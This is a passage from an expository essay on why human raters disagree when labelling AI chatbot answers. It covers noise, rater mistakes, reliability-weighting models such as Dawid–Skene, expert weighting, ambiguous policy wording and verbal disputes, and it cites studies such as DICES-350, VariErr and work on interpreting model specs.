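*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models people of this kind, who have several priorities that each carry authority and can conflict. It contrasts conflict with indifference. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley spares their mother or a thousand strangers may be unable to choose because they care about both, while someone deciding between an old sandwich and a plastic bag has trouble because they care about neither. If the question allows only two answers, both may answer arbitrarily, and their data will look alike.

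The torn rater's answers fit the definition of noise, since only chance determines which concern decides the answer on a given day. But averaging them describes the rater poorly, because "accepts the answer half the time" leaves out the two concerns, and both are relevant to writing a rule. The developer can avoid this by adding the options "I am torn" and "I don't mind", and asking for reasons. Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn what they want. Their respondents were simulated, so the result doesn't show whether real raters would use the option honestly or to skip hard questions.

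Raters also describe priorities that no single question can capture. A rater who wants the chatbot to treat painkillers and alcohol alike has to know what it says about alcohol before judging the painkiller answer. If the alcohol question comes first in one session and last in the next, that rater may appear inconsistent despite applying the same principle both times.

Learning is easier to detect because it usually moves answers in one direction. With a flip rate of 0.1, about eighteen of the hundred people would change their answers between rounds, roughly nine each way. If sixteen moved from no to yes and only two moved back, chance would be a poor explanation, since it produces a split that lopsided only about once in 760 tries. People who learn opposite lessons would cancel out in that count, so it helps to ask more than twice. Someone who answers no, no, yes, yes, yes has probably changed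 their mind, whereas someone who alternates probably hasn't.

Keswani and colleagues found some signs of real change. The models they fitted to a person's sessions agreed less as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some participants also relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have become tired, which would favor the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues concede that the choices alone can't show which happened.

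Changes between answers can also follow a pattern without showing that anyone has learned anything. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then did so again weeks or months later. In two of the myths, the expert often started the same stage of the story one step earlier or later than before. This evidence comes from a single expert, who had also designed the labels, so it shows only that such patterns can occur. Similarly, a rater who changes a verdict may have kept the same principle but moved the point where it starts to apply.

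### More answers from the same people

When a disagreement comes from noise, collecting more answers and averaging them can resolve it. If each person gives an answer that doesn't match their view one time in ten, asking them three times and taking the most common answer reduces the error rate to 2.8 per cent. Repeating every question would be expensive, but a developer can repeat a sample and use the results to correct the rest, as Gordon and colleagues did.

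Removing the inconsistent raters instead would confuse the quality of an answer with the standing of the person who gave it. Standing is a person's or group's claim to have their judgment counted in a decision. Someone who wavers about the painkiller answer still uses the chatbot and has to live with its rules. Removal would also change whose views the data represent. In the kidney study, people who weighed more considerations were less consistent, so a consistency filter would favour those who weigh only one or two. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such a filter can also reverse the majority's verdict.

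The case for removing a paid rater's answers is strongest when the rater clicks without reading. Keswani and colleagues excluded 183 of their 1,410 participants for failing attention checks, which seems reasonable because those responses were poor evidence of anyone's view. A developer who discards such answers still owes the people who gave them another way to be heard if the rule will affect them.

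Correcting for random flips can erase a small minority that really disagrees. Suppose ten people in a hundred reject the painkiller answer, and the flip rate is 0.1. The developer would expect ten rejections even if everybody's stable view were yes, so Gordon and colleagues' correction would reduce the minority to zero. But the ten might be firm objectors, and the people who waver might be others in the group. The developer can find out by asking the ten again. If they had merely flipped, about nine of them will now accept the answer, and if they are firm, most will reject it again.

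The developer should also ask some of the majority again. In the 75/25 example, seven or eight of the thirty people who said no would usually say yes, and two or three of the seventy who said yes would usually say no. If the developer asked only the objectors again, it would find the first group but miss the second, and so count too few objectors.

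## Mistakes and how to decide whose answer is more reliable

Suppose twelve of the thirty people who rejected the painkiller answer overlooked the line limiting the question to healthy adults. They might well overlook it again next week, so asking them again wouldn't reliably expose the mistake. A developer needs a standard that their answers fail to meet in order to call them errors.

One standard is the instructions, which these twelve people misread. A rater who scores the user's message when asked about the chatbot's reply also fails this standard. Another is the facts. A rater who rejects the chatbot's reply because the dose looks too high is wrong if the packet gives the same figure. False beliefs about what users will do with the figure are errors too, but they are much harder to confirm. The last standard is the rater's own considered view. A rater's answer fails it if the rater would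 withdraw the answer after rereading the question and thinking again.

A rater who disagrees with the majority can still meet all of these standards. But the usual statistical methods for finding unreliable raters rely on agreement between raters, because a table of votes contains little other information.

### How much a majority adds

Condorcet's argument for trusting the majority, known as the jury theorem, depends on how often each rater is right. If three raters are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right 0.6³ = 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2 per cent of the time, so their majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than any one of them. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time, and adding more such raters lowers that figure, to about 2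 per cent with 101 raters.

Raters are rarely equally reliable. If one is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, a simple majority of the three is right 79.2 per cent of the time, so the developer would do better to follow the best rater and ignore the others. More generally, the developer can weight each vote by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the rater is right.

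The weight comes from comparing how probable the votes would be under each possible truth. Suppose the 90 per cent rater says the chatbot's figure matches the packet, the two 60 per cent raters say it doesn't, and both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand. If the figure matches, these votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it doesn't, they have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds are therefore four to one that the figure matches, although the vote was two to one against. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each rater contributes log(p / (1 − p)). With natural logarithms, the best rater contributes 2.20 and each of the others 0.41, so the best rater outweighs five 60 per cent raters but not six.

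A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right 40 per cent of the time gets −0.41, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no". Reversing answers this way makes sense for a rater who keeps reading a scale backwards, but it would be absurd for one whose moral view is unpopular.

Like Condorcet's theorem, the weights are valid only if the question has a correct answer and raters make mistakes independently. Without a correct answer, p has no meaning. Extra votes may add nothing if the raters' mistakes are not independent. For example, if three raters who are each right 60 per cent of the time all look up the dose on the same unreliable website, they are right or wrong together, so their majority is also right 60 per cent of the time.

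### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A developer can estimate p by mixing in questions whose answers are already known. When there are no such questions, the classic alternative is a model that Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed for errors in patient records. It estimates the true answers and each person's error rates together. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, use a version of it to compare AI systems, with these steps:

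1. Use the majority's answers to estimate how common each true answer is, and assume for now that every rater is nearly always right.
2. For each question, calculate the probability of each possible true answer, using the same multiplication as in the packet example.
3. Compare each rater's answers with those probabilities, and re-estimate how often the rater gives each answer when each possible answer is true.
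4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Each rater has a table of error rates instead of a single accuracy figure, which is useful when a rater is strict or lenient. Suppose a strict rater rejects 95 per cent of unacceptable answers but also 70 per cent of acceptable ones. A rejection from this rater is weak evidence, because it multiplies the odds that an answer is unacceptable by only 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4. The rater's approval is much stronger evidence, multiplying the odds that an answer is acceptable by 0.30 / 0.05, or 6.

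The method works well when questions have a correct answer. Bonagiri and colleagues tested it on simulated raters, up to 40 per cent of whom were adversarial. As that share rose, majority voting became much less accurate, while the Dawid–Skene model stayed closest to the true scores. But every method ranked the simulated AI systems almost perfectly, so a developer who only wants to know which system is better may not need the more complicated method.

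The estimates can also be implausible. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* reports that the standard way of fitting the model often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's original paper. A rater with an estimated error rate of zero has infinite weight and would overrule any number of raters with estimated error rates above zero. Bonagiri and colleagues guard against this by using prior assumptions that pull the estimates away from 0 and 1.

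### How a consistent minority comes to look incompetent

The Dawid–Skene model can estimate high error rates when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the 100 raters judge 100 chatbot answers. They all reject the same 20 and accept the same 50. The remaining 30 answers give drug doses, and 30 raters reject all of these on principle while the other 70 accept them.

Which group appears incompetent depends only on which is smaller, because the model starts from the majority view. Here it treats 80 answers as acceptable and 20 as unacceptable. By that standard, the seventy lenient raters make no errors, while each of the thirty strict raters wrongly rejects 30 of the 80 acceptable answers, an error rate of 37.5 per cent. Repeating the steps gives the same result. If seventy raters had held the strict view instead, the model would have treated 50 answers as unacceptable and counted the lenient raters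 as missing 30 of them.

As early as 2021, *Dealing with Disagreements* warned that singling out raters who often differ from the majority could exclude their perspectives. In simulations in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), the Dawid–Skene model and similar methods kept recovering the majority's answers but missed more of the minority's as the two groups disagreed more often. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their own method could obscure genuine minority perspectives.

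Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied the problem using real people's answers in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They needed datasets that still included the raters whom earlier quality checks had identified as spammers, meaning people who answer without doing the task properly. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. One was DICES-350, in which 123 people, 19 of them spammers, judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The other was a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers.

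Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters with three common methods and removed those with the lowest scores. Two methods measured agreement with other raters. The third, MACE, is related to the Dawid–Skene model and assumes that a rater either gives the correct answer or is spamming. All three often removed genuine raters who disagreed with the others. Once more than about 5 per cent of raters had been removed, every method moved the average ratings further from those of the genuine raters. Spammers made up 15 per cent of the raters in DICES-350, so even a developer who knew that figure would have made the averages worse by removing that many.

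The methods failed partly because they target the wrong behaviour. Most spammers' answers resembled everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who clicks "safe" every time will often agree with the majority, while a careful rater with unusual views will not. Fleisig and colleagues recommend evidence that doesn't depend on agreement, such as how long a rater spends on each item and test questions with unambiguous answers. Their list of spammers may contain mistakes, since it came from the datasets' quality checks.

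### Asking raters to judge their own reasons

A developer can avoid using the majority as the standard by asking raters whether they stand by their answers. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this for a language task in *VariErr NLI*. Raters read a short passage and a statement, then decided whether the statement was true, false or undetermined, given the passage. The 500 items came from an earlier project with one hundred raters per item, and raters had disagreed on every item.

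In the first round, four trained raters gave each item one or more labels and wrote a sentence explaining each label, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, each rater saw all the pairs without names, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the raters who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

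One passage said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and four raters judged the statement that they can cost as much as $5. Two called it undetermined because the passage gives no maximum price. The third called it true, and the fourth called it false because the passage says cents, not dollars. In the second round, the third and fourth raters rejected their own explanations, which left only "undetermined". The third rater and one of the first two accepted the fourth's explanation for "false", and the other rejected it.

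The raters had given 878 labels across the 500 items, counting each distinct label once per item. They withdrew 129 of these, or 15 per cent. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, but the items still had 1.5 labels each on average, so a good deal of disagreement remained after the raters withdrew the labels they admitted were mistakes. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only the explanations that most of the other raters accepted, alpha rose to 0.69. Deleting labels that other people reject is almost bound to increase agreement, so that figure is less impressive than it looks.

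Other people's disapproval was also an unreliable sign of error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels from least to most supported by the other raters. Of the 100 least supported, 47 were errors, meaning that everyone who gave the label had withdrawn it. A developer who deleted all 100 would have removed 53 labels that someone still stood by.

Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data using two definitions of error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of producing one. This result is partly circular, because the researchers used the raters' answers to decide which items were ambiguous. When an error meant an answer that the rater later rejected, ambiguity reduced the odds by about a third. Raters were therefore more likely to stand by their answers on ambiguous items, where a consensus standard would most often mark them wrong.

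Chew and colleagues also found that admitted errors varied widely between raters but hardly at all between items. Some raters may have been more careless than others, or more willing to admit a mistake. Certain pairs of raters tended to accept each other's reasoning, but Chew and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove several answers were valid, because two people may share a bad shortcut.

A developer could use the same procedure for the painkiller question. A rater who wrote "the user might be a child" may withdraw that objection after reading another person's note that the question concerns healthy adults, while one who wrote "a chatbot must never contribute to an overdose" will probably stand by it. But raters may refuse to admit mistakes, or abandon a reasonable answer because other people's explanations sound more confident. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested the procedure only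 on their language task, where it took each rater about 41 hours, or roughly five minutes per item.

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) reduced the cost of annotation by having language models write and check the explanations. Removing the errors the models found improved a system trained on the data more than removing the errors people found. But the models wrote explanations for almost every possible label, including many that no rater had chosen. Their checks may help identify weak reasoning, but they can't show what a particular rater would think on reflection.

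### When expertise justifies more weight

An expert's answer deserves more weight when the question has a correct answer that training helps people find, and when the expert has a good record on similar questions. A pharmacist probably meets both conditions on the maximum dose of a common painkiller. A professional title without such a record is weaker evidence of reliability. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview in which a psychiatrist said that psychiatrists predict suicide risk with only 54 per cent accuracy. If that figure is right, their predictions should get a weight of 0.16, less than half the weight given to any rater who is right 60 per cent of the time.

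Treating an expert as infallible also makes everyone else look less accurate than they are. Suppose an expert and an ordinary rater each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree 82 per cent of the time. A developer who assumes the expert is always right will therefore estimate the rater's error rate at 18 per cent, when it is really 10 per cent.

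Weber-Genzel and colleagues suggest that a few trained raters can find errors better than a large crowd. Counting how many of their four raters had chosen a label identified errors better than counting how many of a hundred crowd workers had chosen it. However, the same four raters had decided which labels were errors, so the comparison favoured them.

Expertise about doses doesn't extend to deciding how much risk is acceptable. Jafari and colleagues make a similar point about mental health, where patients, carers and community health workers also have relevant experience. A developer who consults only clinicians has chosen to let them alone define a correct response.

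### Three psychiatrists with the same instructions

Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including correctness, empathy and the severity of possible harm. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising on examples, then rated the replies independently.

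The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the scores that reflects differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 for professional boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and researchers conventionally regard anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists differed most over replies about hallucinations and suicide, and least over those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

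In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user. B cared most about whether a reply would encourage someone to seek help, and C emphasised cultural context. When rating boundaries, C gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A accepted replies that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, which further calibration would not reconcile.

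The interviews support this explanation, but another possibility is that the psychiatrists filled a gap in the rubric in different ways. A score of 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role, which is close to C's standard. A score of 2 described a reply that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. Neither description properly fit a reply that had no disclaimer but avoided diagnosis.

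Part of the evidence for C's coherent philosophy also seems to rest on a misreading. Jafari and colleagues' rubric reserved a 5 for replies with no foreseeable harm, but they take C's harm scores, which were the highest, to mean that C saw the most danger in the replies. Either C thought the replies less harmful than the other psychiatrists did, or C used the scale backwards, which would be an ordinary error. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was noise.

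Whatever the cause, weighting the raters by competence would not have shown whose scores were more reliable. On boundaries, A and B averaged 3.82 and 3.54, while C averaged 2.13. A model that infers reliability from agreement would probably have classified C as too strict, although C's standard may have been the closest to the rubric's wording. No one could check the ratings against what happened to the users either, because the users were invented.

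### Correcting an answer without excluding the person

When a developer can show that an answer is mistaken, the best response is to tell the rater what they missed and ask again. If the twelve people who overlooked the line about healthy adults read it and change their minds, their new answers should count in full. Some may still object for another reason, which the developer wouldn't learn by deleting their answers. If the developer can't reach them, it can give their answers less weight on that question, or none if the mistake clearly explains the answer.

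The reduction should apply only to questions of the same kind. The Dawid–Skene model normally estimates one set of error rates for each rater from all the questions in a dataset. If the dataset mixes arithmetic about doses with opinions about chatbots, a rater who is bad at arithmetic will lose influence over the opinions too. A developer can prevent this by fitting the model only to questions with checkable answers and collecting views about the rules separately.

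If a rater gets a drug's maximum dose wrong, the developer has a reason to rely on a pharmacist for the figure. But the mistake does not make the rater's opinion count for less when the developer decides whether a chatbot should give that figure to strangers.

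## Unclear rules and words used in different senses

Suppose a developer's policy tells a chatbot to avoid offensive language. A teacher asks it why readers object to a word in a nineteenth-century novel, and its answer quotes the word. One rater marks the answer as a violation because it contains the word. Another accepts it because the chatbot is explaining the word, not insulting anyone. Both raters may dislike slurs equally and think the teacher deserves an answer. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses educational quotation as an example of a case that a ban on offensive language doesn't settle. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "minimize harm", which might cover only physical harm or also harm to feelings and reputations.

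Repeating the question wouldn't expose this problem, and neither rater has made an error, since the rule is compatible with both answers.

### Clarify the rule and ask again

The basic test is to remove the unclear wording and ask the question again. In the painkiller case, the developer could add a sentence exempting figures printed on the packet from its ban on "medical advice". If most of the thirty objectors then accept the answer, the wording explains most of the split.

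Some objectors would change their answers even if the wording stayed the same, so the developer should show the new wording to half the raters and repeat the old wording to the rest. Suppose each half contains fifteen objectors. If three switch after rereading the old wording and twelve switch after reading the new one, the clarification accounts for about nine of the twelve switches.

It also helps to test the opposite clarification, which counts packet figures as advice. A rater whose verdict changes to match each wording is applying the rule. One who rejects the painkiller answer under both wordings either missed the change or is reporting a personal view. The developer can find out which by asking separately whether the answer breaks the rule and whether the rule is a good one.

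Language models acting as raters may still disagree after a clarification because they haven't applied it. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, describes an experiment in which model judges received altered definitions of safety. On average they changed 5 per cent of their verdicts, although following the definitions would have required changing more than 15 per cent. They responded more than twice as strongly when the researchers presented the same definitions as a neutral sorting task.

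### Taking the contested word away

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a test that doesn't require anyone to write a new rule first. He begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the tree is always between them, and onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it and behind it. The onlookers agree about how the man and the squirrel moved, so their disagreement is only about words.

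Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and ask the parties to state what they still disagree about. This remaining disagreement has to be part of the original dispute, meaning that settling it either way would also settle the original question. If they find such a disagreement, and it isn't itself about words, the dispute was at least partly substantive. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

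If the two raters stop using the word "offensive", they might agree that the reply contains a slur, that it demeans nobody and that the chatbot was right to quote the slur. In that case, they disagreed only about what "offensive" means. But if one of them still thinks the chatbot should have described the slur without printing it, a better definition won't settle their disagreement. Chalmers also suggests replacing the disputed word with numbered versions. The raters could call language offensive-1 if it contains a slur and offensive-2 if it demeans someone, then discuss which kind a chatbot should avoid.

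The test has an exception for very basic terms. If a language had only one moral word, such as "good", people who stopped using it might be unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English. He also points out that verbal disputes can matter a lot, as when a court has to decide what counts as murder. James's onlookers can drop the subject, but a developer has to choose a meaning because raters will apply the rule to thousands of other replies.

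People can also agree on a word while meaning different things by it. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) distinguish how people evaluate a thing from how they represent it, which is roughly how they picture it and connect it to other things. Early Earth-centred and Sun-centred models predicted very similar positions for the planets in the sky. Galileo and Pope Urban VIII could therefore have agreed about the date of an eclipse even though their pictures of the solar system were incompatible.

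Two raters might likewise differ over the painkiller answer because one pictures a person reading a packet aloud and the other pictures a consultation. Researchers often study representations by asking people which items are similar, so a developer could ask the raters whether the chatbot's answer is more like a label or a pharmacist's recommendation. Sending both raters the same overdose statistics might not help. Oktar and colleagues explain that shared evidence can drive people further apart if, for example, one thinks the source is usually truthful and the other thinks it usually misleads. Clearer wording wouldn't remove that distrust.

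### Inferring each rater's rule from past answers

Questioning every rater about every word would be slow, and people often can't say accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues at Apple tried to infer each rater's rule from labels the rater had already given. They call the result an annotator policy model, a small program that predicts which texts a particular rater will call unsafe and is simple enough for a person to read.

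They first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They then removed near-duplicates and merged related terms, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. Software marked the concepts present in each text, about ten on average. The marks show what a text mentions, but not whether the mention is harmful. Every rater's model uses the same marks, so a difference between two models should come from the raters' labels.

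Each model classifies a text as safe unless it contains evidence of harm. One version gives every concept a weight of zero or more and predicts "unsafe" if the weights of the concepts present reach a threshold. The other learns a list of rules, each a combination of concepts, and predicts "unsafe" if any rule applies. Oesterling and colleagues chose this one-sided design because it is easier to describe what makes a text unsafe than to list everything that makes one safe. The design also prevents absurd rules, such as calling a text unsafe because it doesn't mention food.

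The disadvantage is that no concept can count in a text's favour. For example, a rater may object to slurs except in lessons about them. The model can represent that exception only indirectly, perhaps with a rule that requires both a slur and an attack on someone.

Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five language models acting as raters. They summarise its accuracy as above 80 per cent, but their detailed results range from 71 to 83 per cent for these raters and from 76 to 91 per cent for the published labels of the two datasets they used. The rule-list version caught only 47 to 78 per cent of the texts that each model rater had called unsafe.

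They then created two artificial raters with a known difference by telling GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when it played "Alice" and drugs as safe when it played "Bob". The method recovered the difference. The concepts that only Alice's policy model used all concerned drugs, and those that only Bob's used all concerned weapons. Differences between real people are likely to be smaller and less consistent. In another test, GPT-4o edited texts to remove whatever a policy model had flagged. The raters' new verdicts matched the policy models' predictions for most of the edited texts, but some of the edits only added a disclaimer.

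### What the method found in human ratings

For human judgments, Oesterling and colleagues used DICES-350, the dataset in which 123 people rated the same 350 chatbot conversations, giving 43,050 overall verdicts. The users were trying to provoke bad replies, and the raters judged the chatbot's response. Safety experts supplied a reference label for each conversation. The team learned a list of rules from each rater's labels and another from the experts' labels, then looked for rules that were on a rater's list but not on the experts' list.

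Some raters called conversations unsafe when the user had said something harmful but the chatbot had responded safely. Oesterling and colleagues conclude that these raters misunderstood the task and judged the whole conversation. That would be an error, because the instructions asked about the chatbot.

Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. They seemed to regard its silence as acceptance. Some objected to follow-up questions, which could encourage a user to continue with a harmful topic. The experts had labelled both kinds of reply safe. But Oesterling and colleagues think the instructions did not make clear how to rate these replies, and that the objection to changing the subject has merit.

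For the third finding, the team built a policy model for each demographic group from that group's majority verdicts. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters objected to a reply about tea for a cough because it could pass for medical advice, but raters with a high-school education or less accepted it. Rules found in only one group's model generally applied to conversations on which the groups disagreed, though some, especially in comparisons involving white raters, were just another way of describing verdicts that both groups shared. Oesterling and colleagues warn against treating group membership as the cause of these differences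 or using it to predict an individual's views.

The researchers themselves classified the first pattern as a mistake, the second as an unclear policy and the third as a difference in values. They acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why. A rater who dislikes a change of subject may have read the instructions differently, or may have understood them and still believe that a chatbot should challenge prejudice. The researchers could have separated these explanations by clarifying the instructions and asking the raters again, but they didn't.

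Individual rules also deserve some caution. The accuracy figures come from model raters and published labels, not from the 123 people in DICES. Each person supplied only 350 labels, few enough that a program can easily learn a coincidental combination of concepts. The 123 also include the 19 people whom earlier quality checks identified as spammers. The method seems most useful for choosing which part of a policy to clarify and test first.

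### Context for some cases, guidelines for others

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, collected new ratings after changing what raters saw. They use "ambiguity" to mean a lack of information about the item, as when a comment is shown without the post it replied to. They count unclear rules as "disagreement", along with differences of perspective.

To separate uncertainty from disagreement, the researchers asked raters to mark a range of acceptable scores for each item instead of a single score. A wide range meant a rater was unsure. If different raters' ranges overlapped less than chance would predict, the raters disagreed. The items were 50 pairs of words to rate for similarity and 50 Wikipedia discussion comments to rate for toxicity. One set of raters saw the items alone, a second also saw context, and a third saw new guidelines, which other workers had written after discussing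 disputed items in groups of two or three.

Among the tenth of items with the most ambiguity, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4 per cent for word pairs and 25.7 per cent for comments. Among the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2 per cent for word pairs and 11.2 per cent for comments. A tenth of 50 items is only five, and the five most extreme items in one round will usually look less extreme in the next, even without a remedy. But using guidelines for ambiguity or context for disagreement brought no significant improvement, which suggests that the gains weren't just luck.

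When Chen and Zhang simulated applying each remedy only to the items that most needed it, both measures fell on average, but not by a statistically significant amount. Guidelines applied to every item had no significant effect on disagreement. Some were too narrow to help with many items, such as one that exempted statements about policies from being rated toxic. Others were vague. One classed condescending statements as probably toxic, so raters had to decide what was condescending.

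### Gaps and conflicts in AI rules

Courts have long had to apply general words to cases that no legislator foresaw. He and colleagues borrowed from law to study the same problem in AI. They adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and asked five language models whether replies in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed more than 85 per cent of the time about a rule that required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

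Judges limit their own freedom by following accepted methods of interpretation, such as keeping to the narrow meaning of a text or looking to its purpose. He and colleagues took the five rules that the models disagreed about most and told all the models to interpret them using the same method. They tested twelve methods this way. Using a shared method generally reduced disagreement, although for some rules only a few of the methods helped.

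They also used a model to rewrite five rules. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly, and the 70/30 painkiller vote would score 0.88. One rule required the chatbot to "minimize overall threats to humanity". The model rewrote it to require prioritising actions that reduce global risks and harm, and average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The experiment used a single model to interpret each rule in twelve ways, so human raters might not agree as readily.

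Rules can also conflict when each is clear by itself. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) took 21 principles from a public consultation and used GPT-4o to judge which of two chatbot answers each principle favoured. In two training datasets, the principles conflicted on 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. On the rest, they either agreed or favoured neither answer.

Where the principles agreed on which answer was better, human raters still preferred the other one 28.9 per cent of the time in one dataset and 14.4 per cent in the other. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because the raters hadn't been working from these principles. GPT-4o had also decided what each principle implied, a limitation that Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. Their analysis also shows that a developer can't simply keep adding rules, because more principles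 cover more cases but create more conflicts. Narrower principles conflict less often but cover fewer cases.

Developers can search for these problems before raters run into them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. The models violated the specifications 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where they disagreed most. The scenarios also exposed principles that contradict each other and wording too coarse to distinguish better answers from worse ones. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), such failures appeared even among models trained on the same specification.

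Disagreement between models is therefore an easy way to find passages that need work, but agreement doesn't prove that a passage is clear, because the models may share a misreading. The tests also date from 2025, before OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that a general principle doesn't determine how to apply it to a particular case, so any revision will leave some room for discretion.

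### When a clearer rule is a moral choice

Some clarifications are uncontroversial. If raters don't know whether to score a whole conversation or only the last reply, most will accept either instruction. Others decide the question that people disagree about.

In one rewrite, He and colleagues replaced a rule that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty with a rule that it must not "promote or condone" them. (One passage in their article reverses the two wordings.) A factual account of medieval torture that condemns nothing would break the original rule and satisfy the new one. Average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027, and most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But the rewrite removed the chatbot's duty to condemn cruelty, which some people would consider a moral loss.

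Oesterling and colleagues make the same point about a rule that tells a model to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who defines those words more precisely has to favour some people's understanding of them over others'. Similarly, an exemption for quoted slurs gives more weight to the teacher's lesson than to the distress of readers who don't want to see the word at all.

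A developer can detect this by showing raters both wordings, then asking what each one permits and which one the developer should adopt. In the painkiller case, 95 of the hundred raters might agree on what each wording permits, but the group might split 60 to 40 on which is better. Clarifying the old rule would then have revealed a disagreement about facts or values that a definition can't settle.

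### New wording needs new votes

Whoever has authority over the rule must rewrite it. For a chatbot's general policy, this is usually the developer, within legal limits. Raters' conflicting answers are good evidence that the rule is unclear, but being hired to apply a policy doesn't give them the authority to write it. If seventy of them think "medical advice" excludes packet figures, the developer learns how most people read the phrase, but not whether a chatbot should give out those figures.

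The developer should also explain its choice. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how judges decide cases that existing law leaves open by appealing to considerations such as justice and policy, then give reasons that guide later decisions. If a developer exempts figures printed on the packet because users can already read them there, raters can infer how to treat a figure from a public health website, and people who think the reason is bad can challenge it. Caputo and colleagues observe that constitutional AI has no equivalent of the legislative records that help courts interpret unclear laws.

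Votes cast under the old wording shouldn't count as votes on the new one, because people were answering a different question. Of the 70 people who accepted the painkiller answer, 30 might oppose letting chatbots discuss doses and have accepted the answer only because they thought the ban didn't cover it. Of the 30 who rejected it, five might favour an exemption but have thought the ban required them to reject the answer. An explicit exemption would then have the support of 45 people, not 70. The developer should store the old votes with the wording used at the time, collect new votes on the cases that the change affects, and ask people about the new rule itself before claiming that they support it.

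## Separating disagreement about facts from disagreement about values

Suppose a developer has rewritten its rule on answering questions about drug doses so clearly that all 100 raters read it the same way, and 40 of them still oppose it. Some of the 40 may think the rule will cause more overdoses than its supporters expect. Others may expect the same number of overdoses as the supporters but give more weight to preventing them.

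### How a belief and a weight make one verdict

A person's verdict on the painkiller answer depends on how likely they think it is to cause harm, and on how much the harm matters to them compared with the benefit. In the simplest model, the answer always gives the user a benefit worth 1. With probability p, it also causes a harm that the person considers w times as bad as the benefit is good. The person accepts the answer if p × w is below 1, because the benefit then outweighs the expected harm. The table applies this rule to three invented raters, first with their own estimates of p and then with a shared estimate of 2 per cent.

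| Rater | Estimated chance of harm | Weight of the harm | Chance × weight | Verdict | Chance × weight at 2% | Verdict at 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
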